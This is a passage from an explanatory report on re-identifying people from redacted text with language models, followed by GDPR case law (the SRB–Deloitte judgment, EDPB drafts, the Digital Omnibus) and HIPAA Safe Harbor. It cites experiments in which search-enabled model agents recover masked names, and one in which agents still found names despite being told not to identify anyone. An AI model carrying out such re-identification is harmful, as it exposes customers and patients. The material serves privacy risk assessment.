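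A fair test needs texts that the model has never seen and whose redacted details the researchers know. Public collections of sensitive text usually have the real details removed already, so researchers can't check the model's guesses. The details in synthetic texts are known, but the models that generate these texts are trained on the same web data as the attacking model. If both tend to produce "James Smith" as an American name, the attacking model will sometimes guess correctly without any evidence from the text.

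This leaves private data, which companies and hospitals have good reason to withhold. Ochs and Habernal asked their university's ethics board for permission to use leaked documents. The board refused, partly because the people concerned had not consented and partly because a working attack could expose people in texts already published. It suggested synthetic data instead.

They then ran two small experiments on public texts that the model had probably not seen. One used 28 Czech court announcements from 2018. The courts remove the links to such notices within 30 days, but these files had stayed online and the researchers found them by chance. The other used transcripts of 41 travel videos, each with fewer than 100 views, uploaded after OpenAI released the attacking model, gpt-oss-120b. Presidio and spaCy masked the personal data. The model had three guesses at each masked item, and only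 an exact match counted.

| Result | Court announcements | Travel videos |
|---|---|---|
| Masked items | 805 | 1,120 |
| All items recovered | 5.5% | 19.1% |
| Places recovered | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| People's names recovered | 0.8% | 15.5% |

The 0.8% is about two names out of 243. The model found names in the court documents because Presidio had masked a name in some places and missed it in another. In the videos, most of the recovered names belonged to public or religious figures, such as Buddha, and the model never recovered the names the video makers used for themselves. It identified many places from phrases the software had missed, such as "I Love NY gift shop", so much of the apparent inference relied on detection errors.

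These low rates don't show that redaction works. The model had no web search and only one prompt, and exact matching marks "Manhattan" wrong where the original has "New York". Ochs and Habernal think attacks on redacted text may well succeed. They conclude that only private data can settle the question, and that public researchers can't use such data in a way others can check. They call for formal models that specify what an attacker knows beforehand.

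Their objection also applies in part to the newer work. With web search switched off, three of the models Wen and Li tested identified 15% to 28% of the 822 interviewees from memory. Lermen and colleagues suspect that most models were trained on Reddit and Hacker News, but they note that longer reasoning improved their results, which memorisation alone would not explain.

How much re-identification matters depends on what the redaction is meant to hide. A model that fills in a celebrity's name in a biography it was trained on reveals nothing new. But a vet's name and job may be public while their complaint, their unpaid bill or the illness they mentioned is not. The harm comes from connecting the two, and it is the same whether an attacker uses a model's memory or a search engine. A customer with no public trace is much safer from both methods.

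### Who could identify a customer from a ticket

A company that sends redacted tickets to a model provider shows them to far fewer people than one that publishes them. Privacy researchers often assume a provider that runs the service honestly but is curious about what it receives. In Gu and colleagues' version, the provider sees the redacted prompt and the model's reply but not the table of real values. Their analysis excludes attacks that use records about the particular person, which are exactly what makes indirect identifiers dangerous. The vet's ticket shows how much those records matter:

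| Reader | Other data available | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's staff | The web and the company's other prompts | About 15 vets, or fewer if another ticket adds a clue |
| Thief who steals the provider's logs | The web and other stolen databases | About 15 vets, or one if a database lists the boiler |
| Opponent in a lawsuit who obtains the company's records | Installation records | One vet |
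| Employee with the customer list | Installation records | One vet |

Placeholders that stay the same from ticket to ticket make the provider's task easier, because the clues add up.

A provider may be able to identify who wrote an anonymous prompt if it also holds chats that the same person had under their own name. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* They compared the embeddings of new conversations with those of known users, and set the threshold so that the attack wrongly matched at most 10% of unknown users. The attack recognised at least one conversation from 50% to 75% of about 30 programmers, but from at most about 10% of users in a general chat collection. Rewriting the prompts to disguise their style made almost no difference.

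This attack identifies the writer of a prompt, who in a company is usually an employee. But a ticket often contains the customer's own words, and the customer may have asked the provider's chatbot about the same problem. Pham and colleagues did not test whether the attack could match the ticket to the customer's chatbot conversation.

Anyone can read a published ticket, including a former partner or a journalist willing to spend $4 to identify one person. The publisher can't recall it, and it stays available as models improve. A model provider that receives tickets in prompts has less reason to identify people. Working through a million tickets at $1 to $4 each would cost $1 million to $4 million, and its customers would leave if they found out. Under the standard retention terms, the provider also deletes most prompts within about a month. These protections depend on contracts and security,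 though, and if a thief posts the logs online, the company that sent the tickets is in much the same position as if it had published them itself.

If the company's own assistant can search the web, its queries may also reveal the vet's job and town to a search company. Telling the model not to identify anyone helps only partly. In Wen and Li's tests, this instruction cut the average success rate from 75.1% to 21.6%, but in 37% of cases where the model didn't give a name, its searches had already found the name. Turning off web search for tickets that don't need it is more reliable.

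A company holds private texts and knows whom they are about, so it can also run the experiment that Ochs and Habernal say outside researchers can't. It could give a few hundred redacted tickets to an agent with web search, ask for names and check the answers against its customer records. The searches would disclose some clues, so the sample should exclude the most sensitive tickets. If most of the correct answers come from job titles in email signatures, the company can delete signatures before sending any more text outside.

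## Whether a pseudonymised prompt is personal data

Even if an agent with web search can't name any customer from the heating company's redacted tickets, the company still has to know whether the law treats those tickets as personal data when it sends them to a model provider. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data but not anonymous data. If the tickets are personal data, the company needs a legal basis for using them this way, has to tell customers who receives them, and usually needs a contract that limits what the provider does with them.

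### Pseudonymised and anonymous data

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Someone is identifiable if an organisation could single them out by means it is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology. Data is *anonymous* if nobody in it is identifiable.

Data is *pseudonymised* if it can be linked to a person only with additional information, such as a table matching placeholders to names, and the organisation keeps that information separate and protected. A company that stores the table in the same folder as its redacted prompts has probably not pseudonymised them in the legal sense.

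This left open whether pseudonymised data is personal for a recipient who doesn't have the table. In January 2025 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, took the view that it remains personal data, according to SCL's *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities* (2025).

### Coded comments sent to Deloitte

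In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) gave a different answer in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025). The dispute goes back to 2017, when the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, transferred the Spanish bank Banco Popular to a buyer and wrote down its shares. The SRB then had to decide whether to compensate shareholders and creditors, and asked the consultancy Deloitte to work out whether they would have done better under ordinary insolvency.

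People who wanted to comment first sent the SRB proof of their identity and of what they had owned. Those who qualified then filled in an online form, which gave each comment a random 33-digit code. The SRB staff who handled the comments could not see the identity records. In June 2019 the SRB gave Deloitte 1,104 comments about the valuation, with their codes, through a secure server. Only the SRB could use the codes to identify who wrote each comment.

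The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU bodies, received five complaints that the SRB's privacy statement had not mentioned Deloitte. The EDPS found that the SRB had broken its duty to inform people. The SRB argued that Deloitte had not received any personal data. The General Court, the EU's lower court, annulled the EDPS's decision in 2023, and the EDPS appealed.

### What the Court decided

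The CJEU held that an opinion necessarily relates to the person who expressed it, so the comments in the case related to the people who wrote them. The case concerned a separate regulation for EU bodies, but the Court interprets the definition of personal data the same way under that regulation and the GDPR. A customer's complaint about a boiler therefore probably relates to the customer as well as the boiler.

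The Court rejected the EDPS's argument that pseudonymised data is always personal data for everyone because somebody holds the information that identifies people. The comments were personal data for the SRB, which held that information. They might not be personal data for Deloitte, if Deloitte could neither undo the coding nor identify the commenters in another way, such as by cross-checking the comments against other data. The Court did not decide whether Deloitte met these conditions.

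The Court added that if a recipient passes pseudonymised data to someone who may have reasonable means of identifying the people in it, the data is personal both for that transfer and for anything the new recipient does with it.

The SRB had to tell people about Deloitte whether or not the comments were personal data in Deloitte's hands. When an organisation collects people's data, it has to tell them who will receive it, partly so that they can refuse to provide it. The Court therefore judged the duty from the SRB's position at the time of collection, when the comments were plainly personal data.

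The Court sent the SRB's remaining argument, about good administration, back to the General Court. Both sides then withdrew the case, according to Digital Watch's *SRB GDPR case withdrawn from EU court*, so no court ruled on what Deloitte could have found out.

### The data protection authorities' current position

The EDPB's guidelines on pseudonymisation were still a consultation draft when the judgment came out. Inside Privacy reports that the EDPB consulted 115 participants in December 2025 to help revise them. According to Mondaq's *When Is Personal Not Personal?*, some participants asked for guidance on putting data into other companies' AI tools.

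The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft adopted in July, accept that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. They make an exception for contractors. The GDPR calls an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data a *controller*, and one that handles the data on a controller's behalf a *processor*. The EDPB says that data which is personal for the controller is also personal for its processor, even if the processor could not identify anyone, because companies could otherwise escape the law by outsourcing the work.

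In one EDPB example, a retailer sends customer records to an agency for analysis, and the records are personal data for both. In another, a hospital sends patient records without direct identifiers to a research institute that decides for itself how to use them, so whether the records are personal data for the institute depends on whether it can identify the patients.

This exception is somewhat hard to reconcile with the judgment. The EDPS had argued that Deloitte was not a controller and worked for the SRB under a contract, which would make it similar to the retailer's agency. The Court did not need to examine that argument, and it discussed Deloitte as a recipient for which the comments might not be personal data. The EDPB's guidelines don't bind the courts, so a court could still reject the exception.

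### Placeholders sent to a model provider

The Court did not rule on language models, so the example below extends its reasoning, and the EDPB's, to them. The heating company replaces names with placeholders, keeps the mapping and sends the tickets to an outside model.

The pseudonymised tickets are personal data for the company because it can restore the names. This would remain true if it deleted the mapping but kept the original tickets. The company should therefore tell customers, when they write in, that a model provider will receive their data, even though the provider sees only [PERSON_1] in place of a name.

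Whether the prompts are personal data for the provider depends first on its role. A provider that only answers prompts on the company's instructions is normally a processor, so under the EDPB's draft the tickets are personal data for it too. The company then needs a processing contract, and the GDPR's rules on sending personal data outside the EU apply. Redaction reduces the harm from a leak and helps the company meet its security duties, but the GDPR still covers the prompts.

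If the provider also uses the prompts for its own purposes, such as training its models, it acts as a controller for that use, so its own ability to identify customers matters. It is harder to say whether the provider is a controller when it monitors for abuse, and the contract may not settle the question. The table shows how particular facts would probably affect whether a prompt is personal data for the provider.

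| Fact | Probable effect |
|---|---|
| The provider only answers prompts for the company | Personal data, under the EDPB's draft |
| The provider trains its own models on the prompts | Depends on whether the provider could identify customers |
| The redactor runs on the provider's servers | Personal data, because the provider receives the original text |
| The redactor misses an email address | Personal data |
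| The customer has also used the provider's own chatbot | More likely to be personal data, because the provider can compare the two |
| The provider passes the text to a search company that could identify the customer | Personal data for both companies |
| The contract forbids re-identification | Less likely to be personal data, but not enough alone |

A prompt that leaves out the name can still be personal data. The CJEU pointed to an earlier case about a press release that named nobody, in which it had asked whether readers could identify the person using the internet. For the ticket from the vet in Thornby, a provider that can only narrow the customer to 15 vets has probably not identified anyone, but one more clue in a later ticket could be enough to identify the customer.

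The EDPB also says that identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a way that allows them to be treated differently, even without knowing their name. In its example, an advertising company recognises a person across websites from a code based on their device. A placeholder that stays the same for months might similarly identify a customer if the provider used it to build a profile of them.

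A provider may have no interest in identifying a heating company's customers, but the EDPB warns against relying on a lack of motivation, because motives change and identification can happen by accident. The Court excludes methods that take disproportionate time, money or labour, so a provider might also argue that identification would cost too much. However, Lermen and colleagues put the cost of a search at $1 to $4 per profile, and the EDPB expects AI agents to reduce such costs further.

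Redaction errors make it harder still to call a large collection of tickets anonymous, because even an accurate redactor will probably leave something identifying in a few of them. The EDPB says that a whole dataset counts as personal data if anyone in it is identifiable, unless the organisation handles the identifiable records separately. The provider can't do that if nobody knows which tickets still identify someone.

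For now, it therefore seems safest for a company to treat redacted prompts as personal data both in its own hands and in the provider's. Arguing that they are anonymous for the provider would be worthwhile only if the provider works independently, receives a small, carefully checked set of texts and has little else to compare them with.

### The proposed change to the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting the GDPR's definition of personal data, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, information would not be personal for an organisation that could not identify the person, and would not become personal merely because a later recipient could. The second part was narrower than the Court's ruling on data passed on to other recipients.

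The EDPB and the EDPS opposed the change in a joint opinion, according to GRC Report's *EU Data Watchdogs Back Digital Omnibus Simplification*. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, reported that by February 2026 a leaked draft from the member states had dropped the new definition.

On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its negotiating position. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the Council would keep the current definition and add an Article 25a on when pseudonymised data is personal. The firm thinks the new article follows the judgment and the EDPB's draft, so data could be personal for a controller and its processors but not for an independent recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone. On that reading, little would change for the heating company.

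The privacy group noyb, by contrast, argues that pseudonyms such as user IDs and IP addresses would regularly fall outside the GDPR, and that companies would largely decide for themselves whether their data was personal, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. The Council's text would keep the definition of personal data, so the disagreement is about how far Article 25a would limit it. Another proposed article would presume that companies using AI have a legitimate interest in processing personal data, which would make it easier to justify sending prompts without customers' consent.

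None of this is law yet. The European Parliament must still agree on its position before negotiations start, and EU leaders aim to finish by the end of 2027. Until then, the existing definition and the Court's interpretation of it apply.

### The American list of 18 identifiers

US health law has a more mechanical test. The privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers health insurers, most healthcare providers and their contractors, so it would not apply to a heating company. Under its *Safe Harbor* method, a hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier of the patient and the patient's relatives, employers and household members. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that someone could use the remaining information to identify the patient.

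OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a typical trained detector, has eight categories. The table compares them with the 18.

| Safe Harbor identifiers | Number of kinds | Privacy Filter category |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 1 | Names |
| Places smaller than a state | 1 | Postal addresses, but perhaps not a town mentioned alone |
| Dates other than the year, and ages over 89 | 1 | Dates, but not ages |
| Phone and fax numbers | 2 | Phone numbers |
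| Email addresses | 1 | Email addresses |
| Web and IP addresses | 2 | Web and IP addresses |
| Account numbers | 1 | Account numbers |
| Social Security, medical record, health plan, licence, vehicle and device numbers | 6 | Account numbers, for at least some of them |
| Fingerprints and similar data, and full-face photographs | 2 | None |
| Any other unique number, characteristic or code | 1 | None |

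Privacy Filter's eighth category, secrets such as passwords, has no entry of its own on the HIPAA list. The biggest gap is probably in locations. Safe Harbor requires the removal of towns and counties, and allows the first three digits of a ZIP code only if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people. A detector that looks for street addresses may leave "lives in Thornby" in the text. Detectors also miss some of what they look for, and Safe Harbor requires every name to be removed.

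A text can meet the Safe Harbor standard and still point to someone, because the standard's list of identifiers doesn't include occupations or events. Wen and Li's agents often traced redacted interviews through a role described alongside a project. The "actual knowledge" condition covers this risk only if the hospital knows about it. If a hospital tested its redacted notes with a search agent and the agent named three patients, the hospital could no longer rely on Safe Harbor for those notes. Without the test it still could, so hospitals have a reason not to test.

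The alternative is *expert determination*. A person with suitable statistical knowledge must conclude that there is a very small risk that the expected recipient could identify anyone from the text and other reasonably available information, and must document the analysis. Like the CJEU's test, this depends on who receives the data. An expert can also consider a detector's error rate and what a search agent finds.

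HIPAA treats the sender more leniently than the GDPR. A hospital may replace names with codes and keep the table linking them, as long as the codes are not derived from information about the patient and the hospital doesn't disclose the table. Numbered placeholders meet the first requirement, but a scrambled Social Security number does not. If the rest of the text also qualifies as de-identified, the redacted copy falls outside HIPAA's Privacy Rule, even for the hospital that can restore the names. Under the GDPR, the same copy would remain personal data for that hospital.
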